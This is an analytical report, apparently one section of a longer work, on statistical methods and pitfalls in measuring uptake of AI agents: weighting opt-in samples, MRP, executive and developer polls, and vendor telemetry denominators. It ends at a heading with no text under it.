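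Propensity weighting gives each respondent i a weight of 1/π_i, where π_i is that person's chance of ending up in the sample, so someone with a 1 in 300 chance stands for 300 people. The designers of a random sample set the chance of an invitation, but researchers using an opt-in sample have to estimate the chance of inclusion. They typically combine the volunteers with a random sample that recorded the same traits, then fit a model that predicts which of the two samples each person came from.

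If the population in the example of the technology workers is 100,000, the poll reached 700 of 10,000 technology workers, a chance of 7%, and 300 of 90,000 others, a chance of 0.33%. The weights are therefore 14.3 and 300. Their ratio is 21 to 1, the same as under poststratification, so the estimate is again 13%. The two methods differ only when there are many traits, or traits such as age in years that don't divide naturally into cells. Neither method corrects the bias that arises when people enthusiastic about agents are more likely to answer. For example, a propensity model that uses only job and age gives an agent user and a non-user with the same job and age the same weight, even if the user was three times as likely to answer.

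### What the weights cost in precision

When a few respondents carry large weights, the estimate depends heavily on their answers. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of respondents. In the example, each of the 700 technology workers has a weight of 10/70, or 0.143, and each of the 300 others has a weight of 90/30, or 3. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,714, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,714, or 368. The margin of error around the 13% estimate grows from 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points.

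Kish's formula covers only the random error that unequal weights add, not bias. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate of 13% is about as inaccurate as one from a simple random sample of 7 people. A pollster who reported an effective sample size of 368 would have calculated it correctly but still badly misled readers about the estimate's accuracy.

Published margins of error often leave out even the loss of precision from weighting that Kish's formula measures. For Epoch AI's first AI poll, in late 2025, Blue Rose Research surveyed 5,660 adults online and weighted the results to represent registered voters. The published intervals use the unadjusted number of respondents. For an answer given by 10% of the 3,382 weekly AI users, this gives a margin of about 0.85 percentage points either way. If weighting had halved the effective sample size, the correct margin would be 1.2 points.

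### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) keeps the last step of poststratification but replaces the raw rate in each cell with a prediction from a model. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) calls it a "workhorse" of survey research. For agent use among workers, the model might be

Pr(person i uses agents) = logit⁻¹(α + a_occupation + a_age + a_education + a_region)

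Here α is a baseline, and each a is an adjustment for a group the person belongs to. The function logit⁻¹(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the sum into a probability. The model is multilevel because it treats the adjustments of one kind, such as those for the 22 main occupational groups, as draws from a common normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance estimated from the data.

The common distribution pulls estimates for small groups towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. A simplified version shows how much. If a cell has n respondents, its estimate is

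λ × (the cell's own rate) + (1 − λ) × (the overall rate), with λ = n / (n + v)

where v is the variance of answers within cells divided by the variance of true rates between cells. Suppose the overall rate is 10%, so the variance within cells is about 0.09, and true rates differ between cells with a standard deviation of 10 points, a variance of 0.01. Then v is 9. If two of the four respondents in a cell use agents, λ is 4/13 and the estimate is 22%. If 200 of 400 do, λ is 0.98 and the estimate is 49%. The model largely disregards a high rate from four people but accepts it from 400.

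Once the model has a prediction for every cell, including cells in which nobody answered, the researcher averages the predictions, weighting each by the cell's population. Averaging only the cells in one state or industry gives an estimate for that state or industry. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes a variant that also estimates each cell's chance of inclusion in the sample and uses it as a predictor. This helps if people in overrepresented cells also use agents more. It does not correct for differences between volunteers and others within a cell. Partial pooling doesn't either, because if agent users are three times as likely as non-users to answer in every cell, the overall rate towards which the model pulls small cells is also too high.

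### Cells for workers and for firms

For workers, the natural traits to adjust for are occupation, industry, age, sex, education and region. US population counts for these traits come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, and the Census Bureau's larger American Community Survey. Crossing 22 occupational groups with five age bands, three levels of education, two sexes and four regions produces 2,640 cells. A wave of the RPS has about 3,700 employed respondents, an average of 1.4 per cell, which is far too few to estimate each cell separately.

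For firms, the obvious traits to adjust for are size, sector and region. Four size classes, 20 sectors and four regions make 320 cells, which leaves about three respondents per cell in the Atlanta Fed's survey of 1,032 executives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes counts by size class, and the Census Bureau publishes them by size, industry and state. Detailed cross-tabulations are harder to find for many other countries and traits, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) addresses how to estimate without them.

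The researcher also has to decide whether N_j counts firms or employees, because a sample that is efficient for estimating a firm-weighted rate can be inefficient for an employment-weighted one. The table below applies Kish's formula to the size distributions that Allen reports, as if the weights depended only on size class.

| Survey | Responses | Effective size, firm-weighted | Effective size, employment-weighted |
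|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | about 20,000 | 19,400 | 1,350 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 | 440 | 720 |

The BTOS has nearly 20 times as many responses, but its effective sample size for the employment-weighted rate is less than twice as large, because so few of its responses come from the large firms that employ most workers. An opt-in poll of executives at large companies could therefore add useful precision to an employment-weighted estimate if its volunteers were typical of large companies.

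Data on size and sector don't show whether a firm's managers are keen on new technology. The best traits to adjust for would probably be past spending on software or the number of programmers a firm employs, but pollsters would need population counts for these traits by size and sector, and respondents who knew their firm's figures.

### The Xbox election poll

The best-known success of MRP with volunteers is a poll of Xbox users, reported by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. The poll ran during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted responses suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney.

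Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. The possible combinations of these answers formed 176,256 cells. One multilevel model predicted whether a person in each cell supported one of the two main candidates, and another predicted whether, if so, that candidate was Barack Obama. Wang and colleagues took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so that they used only data a forecaster would have had before the 2012 election.

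On the day before the vote, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the median error was 1.8 points. The estimate was also close for women aged 65 and over, at 49.5% compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. The sample had few such women, so their estimate came mostly from how party, ideology and past vote predicted support for Obama among other respondents.

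Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the answers to the Xbox poll for party affiliation and found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates from week to week, and little from people changing their minds. In a random-sample poll adjusted only for demographic traits, such a change can look like a swing in opinion, so here a well-modelled opt-in sample had an advantage over a conventional poll.

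The result depends heavily on past vote. Suppose the electorate is evenly divided, and one candidate's supporters are 1.5 times as likely to answer as the other's. The poll would show 60% support for that candidate, which is 10 points too high. Suppose also that past vote splits the electorate into two equal cells, and that 95% of one cell and 5% of the other support the candidate. The poll would show 96.6% and 7.3% support in the two cells, which average 52%. Adjusting for past vote cuts the error from 10 points to 2 because voters within each cell nearly all agree, which leaves little for selection to distort.

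Adjusting for occupation removes much less of the bias in estimates of agent use. Suppose the true rates are 18.2% among technology workers and 3.6% among others, averaging 5% overall, and users are again 1.5 times as likely as non-users to answer. If a person's job makes no further difference to whether they answer, the unadjusted estimate is 7.4%. Estimating the rate separately for each group and averaging by population share gives 7.2%. Most of the bias remains because users are still more likely than non-users to answer within each group.

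For agents, the equivalent of past vote would be use in an earlier year, with a reliable count of how many people used them then. No official survey provides one. After an election, modellers also learn the true result within weeks and can work out which traits they should have included. No model of agent use has been tested this way. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* quotes an AAPOR task force, which said that opt-in samples had often performed well in electoral polling but that the evidence was "less clear in other domains".

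Some advocates of opt-in surveys accept that statistical correction may not work for questions about technology use. When Goel and colleagues compared their Mechanical Turk poll on social and political attitudes with high-quality surveys, modelling reduced the median gap from 9.1 points to 7.4, about as large as the gap between the high-quality surveys. But they thought it difficult, "and perhaps impossible", to measure internet use with an online opt-in poll, whatever the statistical method. Agent use is a less extreme case, since many people who answer online polls do not use agents. Even so, people who earn money or pass the time by completing tasks on a computer are likely to find new software sooner than others.

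### How the RPS recruits, weights and checks itself

The RPS is the most careful attempt so far to measure AI use with an opt-in sample. The survey company Qualtrics supplies respondents from an online panel of about 15 million people. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a valid response costs $5.50, of which the participant receives $1.65 to $2.75. A wave of 5,000 people therefore costs about $27,500, which makes it affordable to repeat the survey every quarter.

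Qualtrics uses quotas to match the sample to adults under 65 on sex, age, race, education, marital status, children, income and region. It drops people who finish in less than half the median time or who decline to promise their best answers, and staff remove suspicious-looking responses. Even with these quotas, Bick and colleagues found that in the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, 7.5% of the sample was unemployed, compared with 3.4% in the CPS, and 31% had no more than a high school education, compared with 36%.

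The researchers then rake the sample to the CPS on 48 statistics with 295 categories. These include broad occupation, employment rates within demographic groups, and combinations such as sex with education. Including combinations reduces the risk that the sample matches the CPS on each variable separately but not on the variables together. Occupation matters because in 2025 the share of workers using generative AI ranged from 19% in personal services to 63% in computing and mathematics. An opt-in survey that ignored occupation could badly misestimate AI use even if its sample had the right ages and incomes.

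The team checks the result against government data not used in the weighting. Weighting raises the correlation between the RPS and the CPS in the shares of workers by industry from 0.86 to 0.94. For graduates' college subjects, it raises the correlation with the American Community Survey from 0.73 to 0.85. Earnings are also similar, though somewhat higher in the RPS near the top. Earlier papers by the same researchers found close agreement on hours, job tenure and working from home.

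These checks on jobs and incomes make a gross failure unlikely, but they don't test whether the sample has the right share of AI users. That share may be too high, because the college subject most overrepresented in the RPS is computing, mathematics and statistics, which suggests that the panel attracts technical people.

Bick and colleagues themselves found large differences in adoption within cells. Four in five detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six exceeds 70%, so most occupations have many users and many non-users. They conclude that adoption varies substantially among people doing very similar work. Weighting by occupation therefore leaves plenty of room for selection, and in their slides the team call selection on unobserved traits the "key potential concern".

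The most relevant check compares the RPS with a random-sample survey of the same behaviour. Bick and colleagues report that ChatGPT use in the RPS closely matches a 2024 estimate from a survey that recruited by postal address and included people without internet access. This is good evidence that the RPS measured chatbot use well at that time. Later estimates match less closely. In the RPS, 9% of workers used generative AI every workday in November 2024 and 12% did a year later, while Allen cites a Gallup survey from the middle of 2025 in which 8% of workers used AI daily. The questions differ, so the gap of a few points may not come from the sample. Agent use is harder to estimate than chatbot use or daily AI use, because fewer people use agents and early users are probably more unusual.

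Agreement between two commercial online surveys is weaker evidence, because both might overrepresent people who spend a lot of time online. In late 2024, 32% of RPS respondents used ChatGPT, as did 34% in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), which draws on a different commercial provider. The comparison also showed that weighting to correct some traits can worsen others that nobody checks. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 76% of the raw SWAA sample was employed, close to the CPS figure, but the survey's own weights lowered the rate to 59%, so they built new weights.

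Weighting can even correct for a badly designed question. Until August 2025, the RPS asked people whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. That month, the researchers randomly assigned some respondents to this order and asked others about use straight away. Only 79.6% of the first group said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% of the second, perhaps because some people guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. The researchers then gave more weight to users in the 2024 waves, which raised the measured rates by 5 to 6 percentage points. The published figure for late 2024 was 45% of adults under 65, so the adjustment accounts for more than a tenth of it. The experiment justifies this adjustment, but no comparable experiment can show how AI users and non-users differ in their willingness to join the Qualtrics panel.

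### Surveys of software developers

Software developers are among the heaviest users of agents, but no official register lists them all, so surveys of developers rely on volunteers and are weighted to rougher targets than a register would provide. Most of the work is deciding which volunteers to trust. In an earlier survey, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, discarded responses from everyone who came through its own channels, reported only the answers of people who had clicked on Twitter or Google advertisements, and weighted those answers by country.

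JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) uses a more elaborate method for 24,534 developers. It treats people who came through general advertisements or referrals from other participants as a baseline, because they are less likely to be JetBrains customers, and weights them in steps:

1. The company weights the baseline to its own estimates of the number of professional developers in 19 regions.
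2. It sets students and unemployed people at 17% in every country, the only estimate it has.
3. It calculates the share of the weighted baseline in each region that uses each of more than 30 programming languages, uses JetBrains products or has never heard of the company.
4. It adds respondents from its own channels and from advertisements aimed at users of particular languages, and solves for weights that keep those shares fixed.

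Many sets of weights satisfy the equations, and JetBrains picks the one with the least variance. For a given total weight, this maximises Kish's effective sample size, so the method keeps as much precision as possible while meeting the targets.

The JetBrains weighting is weakest in its targets, because the shares of languages and products come from other volunteers, whereas the RPS takes its targets from a government survey with a random sample. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for a developer survey and spends half an hour answering it may well be more interested in new tools than most developers, and the weighting would then carry that interest over to the whole sample. Referrals may add to the problem, since developers pass the link to colleagues who probably work with similar tools. For the 2026 survey, JetBrains (2026) offers an extra prize to the participants whose referral links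 bring in the most responses, and its other prizes include a year's subscription to its own software.

JetBrains acknowledges that its customers may still be more willing to take part, and in 2025 it multiplied their share of responses by 0.9. This would have only a small effect on an estimate of agent use. If half the weighted sample used JetBrains products, and 40% of those developers used agents compared with 30% of the others, the adjustment would lower the estimate from 35% to 34.5%. The company gives no evidence for choosing 10%, and it does not weight by AI use.

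## The case for asking executives and early adopters

Random selection and weighting are both meant to make a sample resemble the population. Researchers who survey executives or early adopters instead see an advantage in unusual respondents. An executive knows what a firm has bought and plans to buy, and an early adopter may already work in a way that others will copy in a few years.

### What executives know

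*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for asking executives. AI is changing too fast to extrapolate safely from the recent past, and comparisons with older technologies may mislead. Nobody, including AI companies and professional forecasters, knows enough to predict how AI will spread through every part of the economy, because the relevant knowledge is scattered. But senior executives know a good deal about their own firms, so researchers can ask each executive about their firm and combine the answers.

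Surveys of workers can't easily replace surveys of executives. An accounts clerk can report that she uses a chatbot, but she may not know that her employer has signed a contract for agents that will process invoices from next spring. Executives can also describe their firms' plans. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI and that 75% expected to use it within three years. But plans can go wrong, and business leaders polled by the consultancy McKinsey in 2025 expected more job cuts from AI than they reported a year later.

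Executives know less about what happens after the purchase. A finance director can see that the firm pays for 500 licences without knowing how many employees have opened the program.

### What early adopters show

The argument for asking early adopters comes from research on how innovations spread. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by when they adopt, calling the first 2.5% innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters. He argued that many others look to the early adopters before deciding. In 1986 Eric von Hippel of MIT described "lead users", who have a need months or years before most of the market and stand to gain a lot from meeting it. They often build their own solution because nobody sells one yet.

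A programmer who leaves several agents running overnight has probably already run into problems with cost, security and checking the agents' work that ordinary offices will face later. If one adult in a thousand works like this, a random sample of 2,000 adults would include about two of them. A forecaster who wants to know what people will use agents for could learn more from 200 such programmers than from that sample, and would over-represent them on purpose.

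Von Hippel's method was meant to find out what products people would want, though, and it does not show how many people will want them. Suppose a sample contained only the first 16% of people to adopt, Rogers's innovators and early adopters. When 4% of the population had adopted, 25% of the sample would have. At 8% the sample's rate would be 50%, and at 16% it would reach 100% and stop rising. A forecaster who knew the sample's make-up could multiply its rate by 0.16 to recover the true one. But nobody knows the make-up, because Rogers's categories depend on how early people adopted, which is clear only after a technology has spread. Enthusiasts also take up technologies that never spread much further.

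A forecast from early adopters therefore needs two more numbers, a lag L and a factor c for how far everyone else will follow:

uptake in the population at time t + L = c × uptake among early adopters at time t

The poll doesn't measure the lag or c, and the forecast depends on both. If 40% of early adopters use agents now, a lag of two years and a c of 1 imply that 40% of everyone will use them in two years, while a lag of five years and a c of 0.5 imply 20% in five years.

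McKinsey's latest survey allows a rough test of whether smaller firms follow the path of large ones, treating the large ones as early adopters. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. If smaller organisations were on the same path, they should have passed 27% by 2026, because they started only five points behind and the large ones gained 13 points in that year. One year is a short test, but the result doesn't support the idea that smaller firms will soon be where large firms are today.

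### Five polls and their questions

Other polls of business leaders give very different figures. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) covers large US companies. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills) reports a survey by Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a poll by IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes one by the technology news site VentureBeat.

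| Poll | Respondents | Who they were | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 | Members of its survey panel in 97 nations | Scaling agents in at least one function: 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones |
| Genpact, 2026 | 2,005 | Executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue | Agents in production: 79%. Broad, consistent use: 20% |
| IBM, April–June 2026 | 1,667 | Executives responsible for AI | Agents that start and complete tasks across workflows: 48% |
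| KPMG, April–May 2026 | 204 | Leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue | Deploying agents: 53% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 | Readers and panel members | Allowing or planning production changes without human review: 56% of those with autonomous agents |

McKinsey asked the most precise question. It defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow" and asked about them separately for each business function. As IDM noted, no function had a higher rate of scaling agents than IT, at 12%. The headline figures are higher because they count any organisation that is scaling agents in at least one of 11 functions. Across both size groups, roughly 29% of respondents reported scaling agents somewhere. The rates for the 11 functions add up to 84%, so these organisations were scaling agents in an average of about three functions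 each. The function rates are a better starting point for forecasting how much work agents will do.

Genpact's 79% figure uses a looser threshold. It combines the 27% of respondents with agents in isolated uses, the 32% with agents in some functions and the 20% with broad use. Elena Christopher, who led the research, told Newsweek that respondents could have counted chatbots or copilots as agents in production. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) adds that Genpact's announcement did not define the threshold in more detail. Some of the 79% may therefore not be using agents.

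IBM's poll has a different problem, because it surveyed only people in charge of AI, such as chief AI officers, and so excluded companies where nobody has that job. Suppose 10% of companies have such an executive, and 48% of those have agents working across workflows, compared with 5% of the rest. The rate for all companies would then be 9.3%. The 48% is useful for studying how companies with AI chiefs manage agents, but it isn't an estimate of uptake among companies in general. Even among these executives, only 18% reported full control over AI investment decisions.

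KPMG's 53% is the sum of three answers: scaling agents across functions (29%), orchestrating several agents (18%), and developing or implementing systems of multiple agents (6%). The last group may include companies whose agents do not work yet. For the previous quarter, the same three answers add up to 48%, but KPMG's published rate is 55%. Another KPMG poll shows how much the choice of respondents and question can change the result. Of the 2,500 technology executives it covered in 27 countries, 88% said they had built agentic AI into their systems, according to 证券时报's *报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report from the same month as the 53%.

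Recruitment is also a problem because people apply to join McKinsey's panel, which offers them early access to findings, invitations to webcasts and a private LinkedIn group. These benefits appeal most to people who already follow management trends. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for having too few respondents from a country such as China, but not for having too many who are keen on AI. The respondents are also not all executives. Of the 1,490 whom McKinsey asked about their own use of AI at work, 28% were mid-level managers or individual contributors.

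### Panels run with central banks

*Firm Data on AI* reports a more careful survey of executives. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia each run a regular survey of business executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms the same questions about AI. The American part is the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which Allen compared with the BTOS.

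In the United States and Britain, staff phone candidates to confirm their position and company before admitting them to the panel. The Bundesbank draws its sample from Germany's business register. The American and British panels don't pay respondents. Yotzov and colleagues regard this as an advantage, citing research that found up to 80% of respondents were impostors in paid online surveys of narrow groups such as executives. As in the BTOS, most of the panels' questions are about subjects other than AI, so enthusiasm for AI gives people little reason to join.

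The surveys asked businesses which AI technologies on a list they currently used. In the United States, 78% of firms used at least one, compared with 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. All but the Australian rate weight firms by employment. Text generation with language models was the most common use, at 41%, followed by data processing and visual content at around 30% each. Agents were not on the list, so the best-recruited executive survey has no figure for agent uptake. The researchers plan to repeat the AI surveys twice a year and could add agents to the list.

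Yotzov and colleagues test their panels in two ways, but neither test shows whether the adoption rates are right. First, they find that sales and employment growth in the American and British panels follow the national statistics over about a decade. But they adjust the survey data to the mean and variance of the official series before comparing them, so the comparison can show that the two move together but not that the panels get the level right. Second, they compare executives' forecasts with what happened a year later. In one set of about 36,000 sales forecasts, firms that expected 10 points more growth than others grew by about 5 points more on average. Executives evidently know something about their firms' future, but their forecasts are not accurate enough to use without adjustment.

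The survey also asked executives about their own use of AI, which they can report more reliably than their firm's. In a typical week, 28% did not use it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The researchers assigned 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours to these answers and got an average of about 1.5 hours. On those assumptions, the top 7% account for more than a third of the total hours. American executives averaged 1.7 hours, while US employees averaged 1.8 in a separate survey, so the executives do not seem to be unusually heavy users.

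Hours will become a poorer measure as agents spread, because an executive might spend five minutes giving an agent a job that runs all afternoon. But the data on hours do provide a check on McKinsey's panel. In McKinsey's sample, 1,490 respondents (87%) used AI in their own roles, compared with 72% of executives in the four-country survey. Growth may explain part of the gap, since McKinsey's survey came about six months later and personal use was rising fast. In Britain, the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. The rest of the gap may be because McKinsey's panel attracts people who like AI.

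### Do executives exaggerate?

KPMG's poll gives some support to Allen's suggestion that executives feel pressure to report AI use. In the poll, 76% said pressure to demonstrate value to investors or the board influenced their AI strategy, and 41% said they would consider "token-maxxing", which rewards employees for using as much AI as possible. Leaders considering such rewards may be reluctant to tell a pollster that their company doesn't use AI.

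Pressure to exaggerate is unlikely to explain the largest gaps between surveys on its own. The Atlanta Fed found 78% adoption and the BTOS found 32%, both weighted by employment. If the BTOS rate is exactly right and every adopter answers truthfully, executives would have to falsely report using AI at firms with 68% of the workers whose employers don't use it, since (78 − 32)/(100 − 32) = 0.68. That is hard to believe of people who gave their names to a central bank and gained nothing by impressing it. A smaller amount of exaggeration is possible, and if a tenth of non-adopters claimed to use AI, a true rate of 32% would appear as 39%.

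The executives' other answers suggest restraint. In the four-country survey, about nine in ten reported that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. Someone who wanted to impress would probably have claimed some benefit. They may still have exaggerated adoption, because a board may expect every division to have an AI project long before it expects any of those projects to produce results.

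### What sponsors gain

Most of these polls come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, reports that 57% of organisations deploy agents for multi-stage workflows. *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, by the automation software maker Jitterbit, has a section headed "AI Agents Are Virtually Everywhere". Jitterbit did at least hire an outside firm, Censuswide, to survey more than 1,500 IT decision-makers instead of polling its own customers.

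Sponsors also publish figures that seem to hurt their case. Lichtenberg (2025) covered a survey, paid for by Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato, in which only 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents to run core business processes. According to *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* by ChapsVision, which sells AI software, most enterprises run assistants and guided workflows, and 84% of their leaders had encountered chatbots sold as agents. Genpact's *Autonomy requires trust in AI* (2026), based on a survey of 545 executives, describes most agent deployments as supervised.

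Such findings make deliberate inflation less likely, but they don't show that the sponsors are disinterested. A company that sells AI services gains from a report that most companies have agents but few use them well. In Genpact's survey, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 15% could fully connect their AI spending to profit and loss. Genpact offers a service for this problem, called "Agentic Operations". A sponsor's interest probably affects the choice of question and headline more than the counting. Genpact's data, for example, would also support a headline of 20%.

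### Several respondents from one firm

McKinsey's panel members do not have to name their employer. This may encourage candour, but analysts may not notice when several respondents describe the same organisation. Suppose 20 of 100 firms are scaling agents and each has three people on the panel, while the other 80 firms have one each. Then 60 of the 140 respondents (43%) would report scaling, although only 20% of the firms are doing so.

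Duplicates reduce precision even when they cause no bias. The 40% for large organisations comes from 595 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about 4 points in a simple random sample. If each firm supplied three respondents who gave the same answer, the sample would contain only about 198 firms and the margin would be nearly 7 points. McKinsey labels its figures as percentages of respondents. Readers who treat them as percentages of companies assume one respondent per company, a condition the central-bank panels come much closer to meeting.

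### When different people answer

Defenders of executive polls often argue that the trend is informative even if the level is too high. That is true only if the respondents in each wave are alike, and KPMG's series gives reason to doubt that they are.

| Quarter | Respondents | Deploying agents |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | not stated | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | not stated | 33% |
| Q3 2025 | 130 | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | 130 | 26% |
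| Q1 2026 | 237 | 55% |
| Q2 2026 | 204 | 53% |

The earliest figures come from CIO Dive, and the sample for the first quarter of 2026 comes from KPMG (2026). If nothing had changed between quarters, random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than 12 points. Yet the rate fell by 16 points at the end of 2025 and then rose by 29. Companies are unlikely to have removed their agents in the autumn, then reinstalled them and added many more by March.

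Lichtenberg (2025), in *From ‘fear factor’ to ‘cognitive fatigue’*, reported the rise to 42% as "hyper-growth". When the rate fell to 26%, KPMG objected in *AI at Scale* (2026) that the figure "does not reflect the reality KPMG is observing" among leading companies, and suggested that leaders had adopted stricter definitions of an agent. If so, the series does not measure one thing over time, and the earlier rise is as suspect as the fall. The release also gives the sample as 130 people, while its data tables count 305 answers. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, reports a newer figure of 62% for large enterprises.

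KPMG's industry polls, with 100 respondents each, are just as unstable. According to *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), employee adoption of agents at banks rose from 23% to 56% in a single quarter, while at asset managers and private equity firms it fell from 37% to 22%. The share of companies Genpact ranks as AI leaders rose from 12% to 17%, but Genpact changed its criteria between surveys, and the sample grew from the 500 executives in *The Autonomous Enterprise Is Coming* (2026) to 2,005.

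VentureBeat's poll shows that a sudden change can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations had autonomous agents either let them make some production changes without human review or were working towards it within a year. In August the share was 56%, with 32% already allowing such changes and 24% preparing to. The audience is also far from typical, since only 16% of the August respondents said their organisation had no autonomous agents.

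Chance explains some of the fall. The August figure comes from about 118 people. Renascence, a consultancy, puts the whole July sample at 108, of whom perhaps 90 had agents. With random samples of this size, the true fall could be from about 6 to 32 points.

Plumb considered whether the mix of respondents had changed. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44% in July. In July, 88% of them were favourable to unreviewed changes, which implies about 65% for everyone else. If each group had answered in August as it did in July, the overall rate would have been 0.53 × 88% + 0.47 × 65%, or 77%, so the change in mix alone would have raised the figure slightly. But the rate among final decision-makers fell to 61%, and Plumb concluded that there had been a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations.

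This conclusion is too strong because, as Plumb also points out, the two waves were separate groups of volunteers. The odds of a favourable answer were 75 to 25 in July and 56 to 44 in August, a ratio of 2.4. The whole fall could therefore have occurred without any change in opinion if July's recruitment favoured supporters of unreviewed changes over opponents 2.4 times as strongly as August's did. That is a large difference but not unheard of, since vaccinated people were 2.2 times as likely as others to end up in the Facebook vaccine survey.

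Another answer in the same poll suggests that the respondents did differ. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump, and companies seldom adopt a tool that quickly. The July figure may also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which covered 157 enterprises and came out before the July results, found that about two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If that question had the same base, the rate went from about 67% to 75% and then to 56%, which looks less like a steady loss of trust.

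Asking the same people twice would remove much of this uncertainty. In McKinsey's survey, 552 people answered in both 2025 and 2026, about a third of the later sample. Tinkoff and colleagues report that this group's answers matched those of the whole sample. The match makes it less likely that new respondents caused the rise in agent use at large organisations, although McKinsey did not publish separate figures for the 552. It does not make the 40% figure more reliable, because people who volunteer two years running may be even more interested in AI than those who answer once.

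## The case for counting use from vendor logs and code repositories

AI companies can track the same accounts from month to month without surveying anyone. Their telemetry, the records that software generates automatically, shows which tools an agent used, how long it worked and when a person stepped in. It includes every time a programmer let an agent act without her approval last month, a number she may not remember. Supporters of this evidence trust it most for measuring how much work people hand over without directing each step, the subject on which surveys are least informative.

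Logs are also large enough to study rare behaviour. The March 2026 Ipsos poll found about 90 agent users among 2,021 adults. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it, and the agent took about ten actions per prompt. A poll could hardly produce such figures, because few people keep track of how many actions an agent takes.

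### From events to percentages

A log lists events, such as a prompt or an edit to a file, each with a time and an account. Analysts group the events by account and then into sessions, meaning continuous pieces of work. Anthropic can do this for Claude Code because it runs the product, but it can't do so reliably for its API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore analysed 998,481 individual tool calls from the API, each a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message.

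Counting tool calls gives a different result from counting tasks. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these tool calls, but agents that write code tend to make many calls per task. If a coding task took 90 calls and any other task took 10, coding would account for half of all calls even if it made up only 10% of tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents long workflows for this reason.

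Next, someone has to decide what each session was about, and there are far too many for people to read. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work and how much autonomy Claude had. The company can check some answers against other records. It found that more than 90% of the Claude Code sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes.

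An error rate of a few per cent matters much more for rare activities than for common ones. Suppose agents work entirely unsupervised in 2% of sessions, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both supervised and unsupervised sessions. It would correctly label 1.9% of all sessions as unsupervised and wrongly label another 4.9% that way, so the published rate would be about 6.8%, however large the log.

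The last step is to choose a denominator, and most disagreements about uptake come from this choice. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has given 200 of them accounts with an AI vendor. This month, 100 of them used their accounts, and 40 of those used an agent. Those 40 ran 3,000 of the month's 5,000 sessions.

| Denominator | Agent use |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 60% |
| Active users | 40% |
| Account holders | 20% |
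| Employees | 4% |

All four rates are correct, but only the last measures uptake among the company's staff. The vendor can calculate the first three from its own records, but the fourth requires a list of all employees, including those who never opened an account. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), which proposes a way for companies to measure AI adoption from their own logs, calls such a roster "a structural requirement" because people without accounts leave no rows in the data. In a study of Microsoft's engineers, the researchers knew everyone who was eligible to use the tools.

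### What the logs show about autonomy

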